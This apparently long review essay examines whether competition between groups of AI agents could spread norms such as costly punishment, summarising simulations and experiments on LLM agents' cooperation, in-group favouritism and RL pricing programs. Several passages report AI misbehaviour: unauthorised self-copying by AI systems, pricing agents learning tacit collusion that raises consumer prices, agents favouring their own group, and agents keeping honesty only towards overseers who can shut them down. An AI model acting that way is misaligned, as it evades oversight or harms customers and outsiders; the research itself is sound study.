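In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks lists three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He expects AI agents to meet all three, because developers build many different agents, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever works. For selection to act between groups, the groups must meet the same conditions. Their norms must differ for long enough to matter, new groups must adopt the norms of successful ones, and a group's success must depend on its norms.

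The effect of competition depends most on how much the groups differ. Under the Price condition, a trait spreads only if its benefit to the group is more than (1 − *F*)/*F* times the loss to the individual, where *F* is the share of variation that lies between groups. An operator who assigns agents to teams largely determines *F*.

| How the operator fills the teams | *F* | Benefit needed for each point of cost |
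|---|---|---|
| Copies of one agent in each team, with different agents in different teams | 1 | Any benefit |
| Half the teams 90% cooperators, half 10% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Half the teams 80% cooperators, half 20% | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Agents assigned at random to teams of 4 | About 0.25 | 3 |
| Agents assigned at random to teams of 64 | About 0.016 | 63 |
| The same agent everywhere | Undefined | Nothing to select |

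In the four-player public goods game described earlier, the benefit of full contribution is 0.6 times its cost, so plain generosity could spread under the first two arrangements but not under the next three. Among neighbouring nations, a cultural trait needs a benefit of about 14 times its cost to spread, so group selection could work much better or much worse among AI teams than among human societies.

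If every team runs the same model with the same prompt and no memory of its own, competition can't change the norms, because the winning teams have the same norms as the losing teams.

When each team consists of identical copies and the teams differ, *F* is 1. A generous agent then has no free-riders on its team, so there is nobody to punish and cooperation can spread without punishment. Competition between such teams should therefore produce cooperation but not enforcement. Punishment is more useful in mixed teams, where *F* is lower, for instance when several companies supply agents to a joint project.

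However, *F* measures differences in behaviour, and two copies of one model may behave differently if they have different instructions or memories. In Horiguchi and colleagues' experiment, populations running on the same model ended up with different norms about cheating after starting with different personalities.

### How a group could pass on its norms

A group of AI agents can store a norm in its models' weights, in its prompts or in a shared memory. A norm in the weights passes to every copy of the model, but changing it usually takes more training. Anyone with access to a prompt can copy or edit it in seconds. A norm that exists only in a shared memory, such as a record of past offences and penalties, disappears if the operator clears the record. An operator who copies all three can reproduce a group with its customs, which no one can do with a human society.

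Hendrycks also points out that inheritance doesn't require copying. Agents can imitate earlier agents, and developers who train a new model from scratch still reuse data and training methods that worked before.

Easy copying can also remove the differences that competition between groups needs. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as developers share improvements across separate lines of AI systems. Agents can also share findings with each other. According to Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, about 10,000 agents worked on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, exchanging intermediate findings and building on the promising ones. If a population shares everything, it has no separate traditions for competition to select between.

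*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) reports a similar limit in a simulation of people who choose how to use AI. One way of using it benefited the group in the long run but disadvantaged the individual. This use spread only when people learned much more from their own group than from others.

The spread of punishment depends as much on what agents copy as on how often they copy. Gupta and colleagues describe one way it could spread, in which conformity keeps punishment common within a group and other groups adopt it because that group does well. This works if a struggling team copies the rules of the most successful team. If its members instead copy the agent with the highest individual score, they may well copy a free-rider.

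For competition to favor a norm, the norm must also affect the group's success. If agents on a team work on unrelated tasks and the operator adds up their results, a rule about sharing work makes no difference to the total. Enforcement uses computing time, because agents must read one another's records and decide how to respond. A team that enforces a useful rule wins only if the rule improves its results by more than the time spent on enforcement reduces them.

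### Who does the selecting

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (Boudry) classes current AI development as a breeder scenario. Developers already vary prompts and models and keep the best versions, but they choose the benchmarks and decide what to copy.

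A developer can create selection between groups by scoring whole teams. If the developer scores each agent separately, selection is between individuals, even if the agents work in teams. Unlike war between tribes, this process need not reward aggression. Boudry and Friederich compare it to domestication, in which breeders can favour docile animals.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answer that controlled breeding can still go wrong, because developers can only judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. The same problem applies to norms, since a developer who tests teams for a few hours would not see how they punish an offence that happens once a year. Müller and colleagues also note that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation, which could allow selection without a breeder. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*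 (2026), Rana and Singh reply that regulators can't act on the distinction until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

Customers can also select agents without intending to change their behaviour. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, populations of 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions for payment. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a system prompt rewritten from a profitable agent's prompt. One market fined agents for wrong answers and another charged them for each token they produced. The agents never learned the payment rules or saw their results.

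Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. It fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for text, even though that market put no price on accuracy. Shorter answers were cheaper, and agents that wrote less made more mistakes. Enforcement could disappear in the same way. Customers who choose the cheapest agents might unintentionally select against agents that check on their colleagues.

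The experiment shows that prompts can carry traits from one generation to the next, but selection acted on individual agents, which never interacted. It also shows how quickly selection can reduce variety. In 8 of 10 runs of the market that charged for text, every agent in the final population descended from the same founder.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who could copy one another's agents over 2,000 generations. Each user had one of three models and an instruction to be either collective-minded or selfish. The model wrote a strategy and turned it into code, which played 20-round games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared results with another user and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if that user had earned more.

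The table shows how many users ended up with the collective instruction, and how well the population did on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
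| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection sustained the collective instruction in small groups in two of the games. A group of four is more likely than a group of 64 to be made up entirely of collective-minded agents by chance, and such groups do well. The table of *F* values shows the same effect of group size.

But the effect was weak. If earnings had made no difference, random changes of instruction would have kept the collective share at about 50%. Selection therefore worked against the collective instruction in every case except the shared resource game with groups of four. In the public goods game, each player gained 1 point if everyone cooperated, and a free-rider finished 1 point ahead of a cooperator. The benefit of cooperation therefore equaled its cost, but in random groups of four it must be three times the cost for selection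 to favor cooperation. The agents had no way to punish anyone, and the groups broke up after each game, so no group could build a tradition.

Agents might also select their own successors. Lo and Zhao point to systems that already rewrite their own code, test the new versions and keep the successful ones. In their mathematical model, adaptation by natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long if few individuals start with the best behaviour. If individuals can learn and pass on what they learn, the population no longer depends on those few. When learning is effective enough, adaptation is fastest if individuals also generate several variants and keep the best one.

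The model includes neither punishment nor rival groups, but this result is relevant to how punishment gets started. In the simulation by Boyd and colleagues, punishers deterred nobody until they made up a quarter of the group. If a team of agents could work out a rule for punishing free-riders and write it into every member's prompt, it would not have to wait for punishers to become common by chance.

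Lo and Zhao also show that more searching does harm when agents test their variants against the wrong measure, because they reach the wrong behaviour sooner. Agents that kept whichever variant most raised their own score would probably abandon costly punishment sooner if they searched more. They would have a reason to keep punishing only if they judged variants by the whole team's results.

### Evolving motives by group success

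Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind tested this kind of selection on reinforcement-learning agents in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019, first released in 2018). They trained populations of 50 agents, five at a time, on two games. In Clean Up, which McKee and colleagues later used, players pick apples and clean a river. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who pick too fast destroy the orchard. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to take 50 from another player.

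Each agent had one neural network that chose its actions and another, much smaller one that gave it an additional, internal reward. The internal reward depended on what all five players had recently earned:

total reward = points from the game + *u*(recent earnings of all five players).

The function *u* could reward or penalise an agent for other players' success. During training, an agent learned to maximise its total reward. Only evolution could change *u*, by copying the reward networks that did best and making small random changes to them.

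Wang and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which reward networks did best. In the individual version, each agent had its own reward network, which was judged by that agent's points from the game. In the shared version, all five players in a game had the same reward network, which was judged by the group's total points. In both versions, the networks that chose actions were judged by individual points.

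Without internal rewards, groups earned a total of about 0 points in Clean Up and 400 in Harvest, the score a group gets by picking every apple as fast as possible. Individual reward networks made no difference in Clean Up and helped only moderately in Harvest, because they evolved to be selfish. Groups with shared reward networks did far better in both games, matching agents from an earlier study whose designers had built in an aversion to inequality.

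Individual reward networks also worked well when the researchers grouped cooperative agents with each other, which raises *F*. This matching did not improve results for cooperative agents without internal rewards. Matching was unnecessary with shared reward networks, so any five agents from the population could play together.

In terms of the Price condition, a shared reward network sets *F* to 1 for the agents' motives. No player can have a more selfish motive than its partners, so a generous motive only has to benefit the group. The experiment is a good demonstration that selection by group success can produce cooperation in learning agents. But the shared version both gave the players the same motives and selected those motives by the group's total. Without a version that changed only one of these, we can't tell how much each contributed.

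The results on punishment give less support to the idea that competition spreads enforcement. In Harvest, agents with the best shared reward networks fined one another less often than agents with individual ones. Fines were much rarer in Clean Up in every version. A fine removed 51 points from the group's total, so it benefited the group only if it saved more than 51 apples. Groups whose members already wanted to cooperate had little reason to fine one another.

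This doesn't contradict cultural group selection, which explains punishment in groups where some members would otherwise free-ride. But it shows that competition can make punishment unnecessary when it acts directly on agents' motives. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up isn't a typical case of group selection. Players changed groups after every game, and no group fought or replaced another. They suggest thinking of a reward network as a cultural norm that spreads according to how well the groups that hold it do.

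### Language models with a rival team

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), Tonini and Galke put language-model agents into rival teams. They based the experiment on a theory that repeated interaction and competition between groups reliably sustain human cooperation when combined, but that neither does so alone.

Tonini and Galke had six agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the moves neutrally labelled "action_a" and "action_b". In the first condition there were no teams, and every agent played every other. In the second, two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other team. In the third, the teams still competed, but agents played both teammates and opponents. Tonini and Galke ran each condition five times with each of three small open models, using copies of a single model in each run.

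| Model | Repeated play, no teams | Rival team only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, all rounds | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen3 14B, first round of each match | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi-4 reasoning, all rounds | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Phi-4 reasoning, first round of each match | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B, all rounds | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Cogito 14B, first round of each match | 61% | 71% | 65% |

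Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, as the theory predicts. Cogito cooperated most when it played only against the rival team, and it also did worst of the three models on questions about the rules and the state of the game. In the combined condition, all three models cooperated more with teammates than with opponents. The gap was largest for Phi-4 and smallest for Cogito, though Tonini and Galke show these rates only in a chart.

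However, the agents' instructions also changed between conditions. Without teams, each agent's goal was the highest personal score. When agents played only against a rival team, it was the highest group score, and in the combined condition it was both. The increase in cooperation could therefore come from the new goal rather than from rivalry.

The payoffs in the prompt make this likely. Two players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. An agent that wants its team to score highly faces no dilemma with a teammate. It should always cooperate, because the team then gets 6 points instead of 5 if the teammate cooperates too, and 5 instead of 2 if the teammate defects.

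First-round cooperation is harder to explain this way, because the prompt hid the other player's identity and team until that round ended. But two of each agent's five partners in the combined condition were teammates, so an agent that knew this had some reason to try cooperating with an unidentified partner. That reason was absent when every partner belonged to the rival team.

The payoffs in Tonini and Galke's table also differ from those in the prompt. In the table, mutual defection earns nothing and a cooperator who meets a defector loses 1 point. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 points more than mutual defection in the table but 2 more in the prompt. The prompt is the better guide to what the agents responded to, but the argument about teammates holds for either set of payoffs.

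Agents could protect themselves from a bad partner by ending a match early, but they couldn't fine anyone. No team replaced or copied another. The experiment tested how agents react to a rival, not whether rivalry makes a norm spread over generations.

### Punishment in human groups with a rival

The closest human experiment, an online game that Rebers and Koopmans ran with Dutch students, did include punishment. Players spent an average of €0.39 on punishing free-riders when their group had a rival and €0.17 when it didn't. Spending on punishing contributors stayed between €0.04 and €0.07. But the effect on free-riders was uncertain. Once the analysis allowed for students in the same group having seen the same behaviour, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Rebers and Koopmans count it as significant because they had predicted its direction.

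Students' expectations affected their spending on punishment more than rivalry itself did. Without a rival, a student spent about 0.5 cents more on punishing free-riders for every extra cent they expected the others to spend on it. With a rival, this rose to about 0.8 cents. A student who expected the others to spend 40 cents would spend about 13 cents more because of the stronger link.

Rivalry can also raise contributions without punishment. In a pilot with no punishment stage, 70% of students contributed when they had a rival, compared with 36% to 38% of those without one. In the main experiment, where punishment was possible, the figures were 53% and 40% to 43%, and the difference was not significant. Competition may therefore make people more cooperative directly, as well as making them punish more.

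If language-model agents also punished more when a prompt mentioned a rival, they might just be reproducing human behaviour learned from text. This would still matter in practice, because an operator who set teams against each other would also change how each team treats its own members.

### The missing experiment

A limited search for work from 2026 found no experiment that combined rival groups of AI agents, norms passed from one generation to the next, and punishment that leaves the punisher worse off. An older study by Wang and colleagues comes closest. It had inheritance, selection by group success, and fines that were costly to impose, but its groups lasted for only one game and it did not test what would happen without the fines.

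A direct test would need mixed teams that stay together, since teams of identical copies may never need to punish. Agents would be able to fine one another at a loss to themselves, and new teams would inherit the prompts and memories of old ones. The experimenter would copy the teams with the highest total earnings in one version and random teams in another. The simulated arithmetic market also had a version with random copying, and average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant, but it shows why the comparison is necessary. A model that rewrites prompts might add or remove punishment even without selection.

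A further version would copy the highest-earning individual agents, regardless of their team. If punishment spread when the experimenter copied successful teams but faded in the other two versions, competition between groups would be the best explanation. If it spread just as far when the experimenter copied successful individuals, punishing must have benefited the punishers themselves. Running all three versions again without fines would show whether the winning teams needed punishment.

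## Whether agents' norms stop at the edge of the group

Competition between groups favors whatever helps a group beat its rivals, which can include harming them, as Turkana raiders do. If AI agents acquired their norms through the same kind of competition, those norms might also protect only members of their own group.

### Why war could favour both generosity and hostility

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) showed that willingness to sacrifice for one's group and hostility to outsiders could have spread together, even though people with either trait tend to do worse than other members of their group. Those who are hostile to outsiders do worse because they risk injury and miss chances to trade.

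The simulation had 20 groups of 26 people. Each person is either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant of other groups or parochial, and inherits both traits. An altruist gives up 0.01 points to produce 0.02 for the whole group to share, gets back a 26th of that, and so loses about 0.009 overall. A tolerant person gains up to 0.026 points from peaceful dealings with another group, if everyone in that group is tolerant too. Tolerant, selfish people therefore do best within any group.

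War can reverse this. When two groups meet, the chance that they stay at peace is

*t*<sub>1</sub> × *t*<sub>2</sub>,

where *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of tolerant people in each. If half the people in both groups are tolerant, the chance of peace is 25%. Once a meeting turns hostile, the chance of war equals the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, the only people willing to fight. Suppose these make up 60% of one group and 40% of the other. The chance of war is then 20%, and 14% of the fighters on both sides die in it. If the stronger group wins, half of the losing side's survivors die as well, and the winners' children take their places.

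Neither altruism nor parochialism survives without the other. Altruists in a tolerant world have no wars to win, so they just lose 0.009 points each. Selfish parochial people give up the gains from trade but won't fight. When many people have both traits, wars are frequent, and the groups with the most parochial altruists usually win them.

The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about two thirds of people were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. War in that state killed 3.6% of the population in each generation, less than a third of the rate that archaeological and ethnographic evidence suggests for early humans. A population could switch from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about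 5,000 years.

The model gives good reason to think that competition can produce parochial norms, but the peaceful state shows that it doesn't have to. The result also depends on contests in which one group gains by destroying another, an incentive that teams of agents don't have if a developer scores them separately. Choi and Bowles also modelled genetic inheritance, though they concede that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's parochialism.

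### Punishment on behalf of one's own clan

In *Parochial Altruism in Humans* (2006), Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr tested whether people enforce a norm equally for insiders and outsiders. They worked with two clans in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika, who were not hostile to each other. They used the game from Fehr and Fischbacher's first experiment, in which an observer can punish a player for sharing too little with another. The player had 10 kina to share, about a good day's wages, and the observer could spend up to 2 kina to take three times as much from the player. The researchers varied which of the three came from the same clan.

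Observers punished stingier players more heavily in every combination of clans, so the norm of sharing applied across clans to some extent. But the victim's clan made a large difference. According to *Beware of the Others?* (2006), a blog post about the study, punishment was heaviest when an outsider was stingy towards a member of the observer's clan, somewhat lighter when all three belonged to the same clan, and much lighter when the victim was an outsider, whichever clan the offender came from.

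Players anticipated this and were less likely to share equally when the observer was from their own clan. The researchers also asked players how much punishment they expected, and used the answers to estimate how much they would have given without any threat. This voluntary part made up 57% of the average gift within a clan but only 20% between clans, so most of what outsiders received depended on the possibility of punishment.

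Bernhard and colleagues called their results puzzling for theories of group selection, under which people have little reason to protect outsiders. Choi and Bowles reply that their model can explain the results. Parochial altruists would defend victims in their own clan, while tolerant altruists would punish on anyone's behalf. Punishing an outsider also improves the relative position of the observer's clan, because the outsider loses three times what the observer spends. This explanation is reasonable, but a theory that allows any mixture of the two types could fit many other results.

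Other experiments suggest that the bias depends on the situation. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* reports that most standard experiments with observers agree with the Papua New Guinea study, but that in some other designs people punished wrongdoers from their own group more heavily than outsiders. In *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game*, participants could contribute to a small local group or to a larger group that included it. They punished members of their own and other local groups about equally. One likely reason is that everyone benefited from contributions to the larger group, so an outsider's free-riding hurt them too.

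### How trade and shared rules widen the circle

Groups can also come to depend on each other. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* (Grueter, 2026) reviews evidence that people often build friendly ties with outsiders through trade, marriage, shared information and common defence. In Madagascar, Masikoro farmers and herders get much of their protein from Vezo fishers, who rely on the Masikoro for manioc and maize. A comparison of traditional societies found less conflict between communities that traded more food. The Rendille of Kenya also fit this pattern, since they approved of helping the stronger neighbours they depended on.

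The evidence that trade causes peace is mixed, partly because communities need some peace before they can trade. Grueter notes that the Turkana negotiate periods of shared grazing that usually don't last, and cites a finding that conflicts between trading partners escalate into war more often than those between nations with few trade ties. Norms may matter as much as trade. Societies with well-developed markets usually have rules for dealing with strangers, and their members tend to treat strangers more generously. A norm that applies to everyone can therefore exist alongside strong groups, although it probably needs regular, mutually beneficial contact to last.

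### Favouritism when giving is free

The effects of membership and experience are hard to separate in human groups, because real clans have both a name and a long history. Psychologists isolate membership by assigning people to meaningless groups and asking them to divide money or points between an insider and an outsider. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), a study of agents' bias against people, explains that participants often favour the insider even then.

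*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) used this method on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. The main experiments split eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided 10 points between one member of its own group and one of the other, and saw a record of what it had given and received. Each agent then made separate test decisions, with or without the record and with or without the group labels.

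Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave the insider minus the points it gave the outsider. An agent that gives the insider 8 points and the outsider 2 has a favouritism of 6. The label effect is how much favouritism rises when an agent with no history sees the labels. The history effect is how much more it rises when the agent also sees the record.

Earlier studies of this kind with language models asked agents to divide points that they couldn't keep. Chen compared that version with one in which agents could keep some or all of the 10 points. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

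| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

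When giving was free, models often gave the insider nearly all the points based on a label alone, so there was little room for history to increase the amount. When giving was costly, the label effect fell to about 2 points in the typical OpenAI model that showed one, and history became more important than the label in 13 of those 15 models. Some of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split points almost evenly whether giving was free or costly.

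Part of the change is arithmetic, however, because an agent that keeps 6 points can't favour anyone by more than 4. In a test of the prompt's wording, GPT-4.1 mini kept about 4 points and had a label effect of about 2.6. If it would otherwise have split its gifts evenly, the insider got about 4.3 of the remaining 6 points, or 72%, compared with 81% in the free version. The label therefore still had a considerable influence on how this model divided its gifts. The history effect has a similar complication, because agents that had seen a history kept far fewer points and so had more to give their favourites.

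Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated GPT-4.1 mini's history effect, but nine stronger models showed a clear one with every wording.

Labels can do harm even when agents have nothing to gain from taking sides. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 9 to 25 agents that had to agree on a leader or vote on which members to exclude. The agents ran on several companies' models and succeeded or failed together. When they could see which model family each agent belonged to, they split into factions along those lines, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The factions followed the labels even when the labels were false or were just colours, and disappeared when the researchers removed the labels. Although favouring their own label hurt the group, it did not put individual agents at a disadvantage,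 so the result is compatible with Chen's.

### Copying what the group did

Chen's strongest evidence comes from replacing the ten live rounds with scripted histories. In one script each group favoured itself, in another everyone split points evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other side. In the fourth, each group again favoured itself, but the particular insider had been stingy to the agent and the particular outsider had been generous. The table shows favouritism towards insiders in the costly version, and a negative number means the agent gave more to the outsider.

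| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 | −8.1 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
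| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

In all eighteen models, agents favoured the other group when they had seen their own group do so. Fixed loyalty to one's own group can't explain this, and neither can the amount that agents kept for themselves. Memory of published research is also hard to accept as an explanation, because a model repeating psychologists' findings would favour its own group regardless of what it had seen that group do.

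In live play, GPT-6 Astra split points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but it favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a history in which others had done so. Its even splits may therefore not reflect a principle of fairness. Every copy of Astra began live play by splitting points evenly, so the copies saw only even splits to follow.

Many agents followed their own past choices as well as their group's, though Chen describes them as conforming to the group. When GPT-5.6 Luna saw only its own past choices from the self-favouring script, it favoured its group by 8.2 points, almost as much as the 8.8 when it saw everything. Astra favoured its group by 0.2 points when it saw its own past choices and by 5.0 when it saw other agents' choices. So Astra was following others, while Luna may have been continuing any pattern in the record, including its own.

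Agents extend these habits to strangers through group labels. After live play in the costly version, GPT-4.1 mini's history effect was 3.5 points when it chose between two newcomers it knew only by their labels. When the labels were hidden and the candidates had new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. In the fourth script, the 11 stronger OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider and the four smallest sided with the stingy insider. Capable agents are therefore less likely to judge someone by their group when they know how that individual has behaved.

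### Reprimands, and who bears the punishment

Chen also tested how agents respond when members of their own group wrong them. For five rounds, two named members targeted the agent while the rest of the group went along with it. Afterwards the offenders apologised or returned the points, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened.

In 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, victims favoured their own group most after a reprimand. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its own group by 2.3 points if nobody had done anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. Returning the points made up for the agent's loss, but the reprimand also showed that the group disapproved. Its larger effect supports the idea that sanctions work partly by communicating the norm, as Alam and Rai suggested about fines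 among people. However, the researcher scripted the reprimands, so the result doesn't show whether agents would issue them unprompted. Victims also didn't forgive the offenders, and on the stronger models they still gave them about 0 of the 10 points, however the mistreatment had been dealt with.

In another test, agents learned that a member of their own group had cheated in a tournament. Agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave the cheat nothing, while their treatment of the group's other members changed by less than 1 point. Punishment spread to other members only when the group was complicit. In the earlier test, after the group had gone along with the mistreatment, agents on 12 of the 15 models also gave much less to members who had taken no part in it.

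This restraint matters because collective blame can destroy cooperation between groups. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019) simulated agents that judged all outsiders by the average behaviour of their group. A single failure to cooperate set off a cascade of retaliation between whole groups. Dividing the population into more groups kept the cascades smaller. Language-model agents that keep track of individuals may avoid this problem, although they could judge a newcomer with no record only by its group label.

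An agent sacrifices nothing by withholding points from a cheat, because it can keep them. But agents could also give up 1 point to disavow the cheat publicly, and 96% to 100% of agents did so on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Among the Claude models, all of the Haiku 4.5 agents did, but only 12% of the Sonnet 5.5 agents and none of the Opus 5.5 agents. This is modest evidence that many agents will give something up to express disapproval, though disavowing a cheat doesn't take anything away from it.

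Agents' willingness to pay also depended on how the rest of the group reacted to the cheat. When the others excused the cheat, the share of agents that paid fell to 44% on GPT-4.1, 42% on GPT-4o and 8% on o3. When the others condemned the cheat, some agents also stopped paying, apparently because the group had already made the point. Several models also treated a cheat from their own group more leniently than one from the other group, by between 1 and 4.3 points.

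An attack from outside had no consistent effect on loyalty, though the theory of war and altruism would predict an increase. GPT-4o favoured its own group by 2.4 points more after the other group had excluded, blamed and robbed it, while GPT-5.1 favoured its own group by 2 points less.

### Changing the example

The agents seem to learn their parochialism largely from example, so a different example should change it. Chen's even-handed script reduced favouritism to between 0 and 1.6 points in every model. An operator could probably get the same result by starting a population with a record of fair dealing. Hiding labels that agents don't need, as Del Giudice and colleagues recommend, would remove another cause of division.

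An example has to be repeated before it changes how agents treat others. Chen expected that when a tournament winner shared the prize with the whole group, agents would become more generous to the group's other members. Sharing led some agents to treat the winner better, but it hardly changed how they treated anyone else. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra developed nearly all of their favouritism within two rounds of ordinary play.

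The first few rounds are therefore especially important, and agents enter them with some habits from training. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) found favouritism towards one's own group in the web text that developers use to train models. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were less hostile to outsiders than base models, but not significantly less favourable to their own group. If some agents slightly favoured their own group in the first round, others could copy them in the second.

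How far agents' preference for their own group spreads may depend on how many of them share it. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that trust those who agree with them and learn from those they trust. Some agents overestimated how much they agreed with messages from their own group and underestimated how much they agreed with messages from the other. The agents either split into camps unrelated to their group labels or came to distrust the other group, depending on how strong this bias was and what share of agents had it. An operator who tests agents one at a time could find the bias and still not know which outcome to expect.

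Agents can also learn favouritism from example. An agent that had always been fair among copies of itself could become partisan within a few rounds of joining a partisan team. The main exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which copied generosity towards the other group but largely did not copy favouritism towards its own, even when it had seen nothing else. Whatever produced this asymmetry in training would protect outsiders even when the rest of the group set a bad example.

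## Whether the norms would protect human interests

People may be the outsiders who matter most to a group of AI agents. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a rule has to suit only the people needed to enforce it. If agents need a person's approval, money or labour, that person can punish them by withholding it, so the agents do better under norms that keep the person cooperative. For example, purchasing agents have good reason to keep a rule against lying to a manager who reads their messages and can shut them down, but much less reason to extend it to a supplier who can do neither.

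Other norms have nothing to do with people. The populations in the naming game neither helped nor harmed anyone by settling on a letter, and some of Köster and colleagues' foraging agents enforced a taboo on a harmless berry. Norms like these can still harm people by accident. If agents that share computing time penalise any agent that runs a long job first, people with long jobs will wait longer. An operator could probably replace that rule without making the agents worse off.

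However, some norms benefit agents because they harm people. The best-studied example is a norm among sellers against cutting prices, which they enforce by punishing any seller who does.

### How pricing programs learn to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two simple reinforcement-learning programs compete in a simulated market. In every round, both sellers choose a price at the same time. If there are 100 potential customers, the first seller sells

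100 × *A* / (*A* + *B* + 1) units,

where *A* = *e*<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> depends on the first seller's price and *B* = *e*<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)</sup> on the second's. The 1 stands for the option of buying from neither. With prices in dollars and a cost of $1 per unit, the formula gives the following results.

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Units customers buy |
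|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 | 94 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 | 73 |
| First charges $1.66, second charges $1.92 | $40.99 | $20.20 | 84 |

At the competitive price of $1.47, neither seller can earn more by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge $1.92. If both sellers charge that much, one that undercuts the other gains about $7 for one round. But if the other responds with even one round of competitive prices, the first loses about $11 compared with leaving its price alone, so undercutting is no longer profitable.

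The programs start out knowing none of this. Each one keeps an estimate of the long-run value of every price it could charge, given the two prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, that makes 3,375 estimates. After each round, the program updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round).

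Here *α* controls how fast the program learns. The last term lets a program learn to avoid price cuts. A cut raises the current profit, but if the rival then cuts its price too, the next round begins from a worse position, which lowers the estimate for cutting. The programs also try prices at random, less often as training goes on.

Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

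profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings, and 85% in the setting examined most closely. The programs kept prices high by punishing a price cut for a limited time and then gradually returning to the earlier prices. Nobody had told them to do this, and they could communicate only through their prices.

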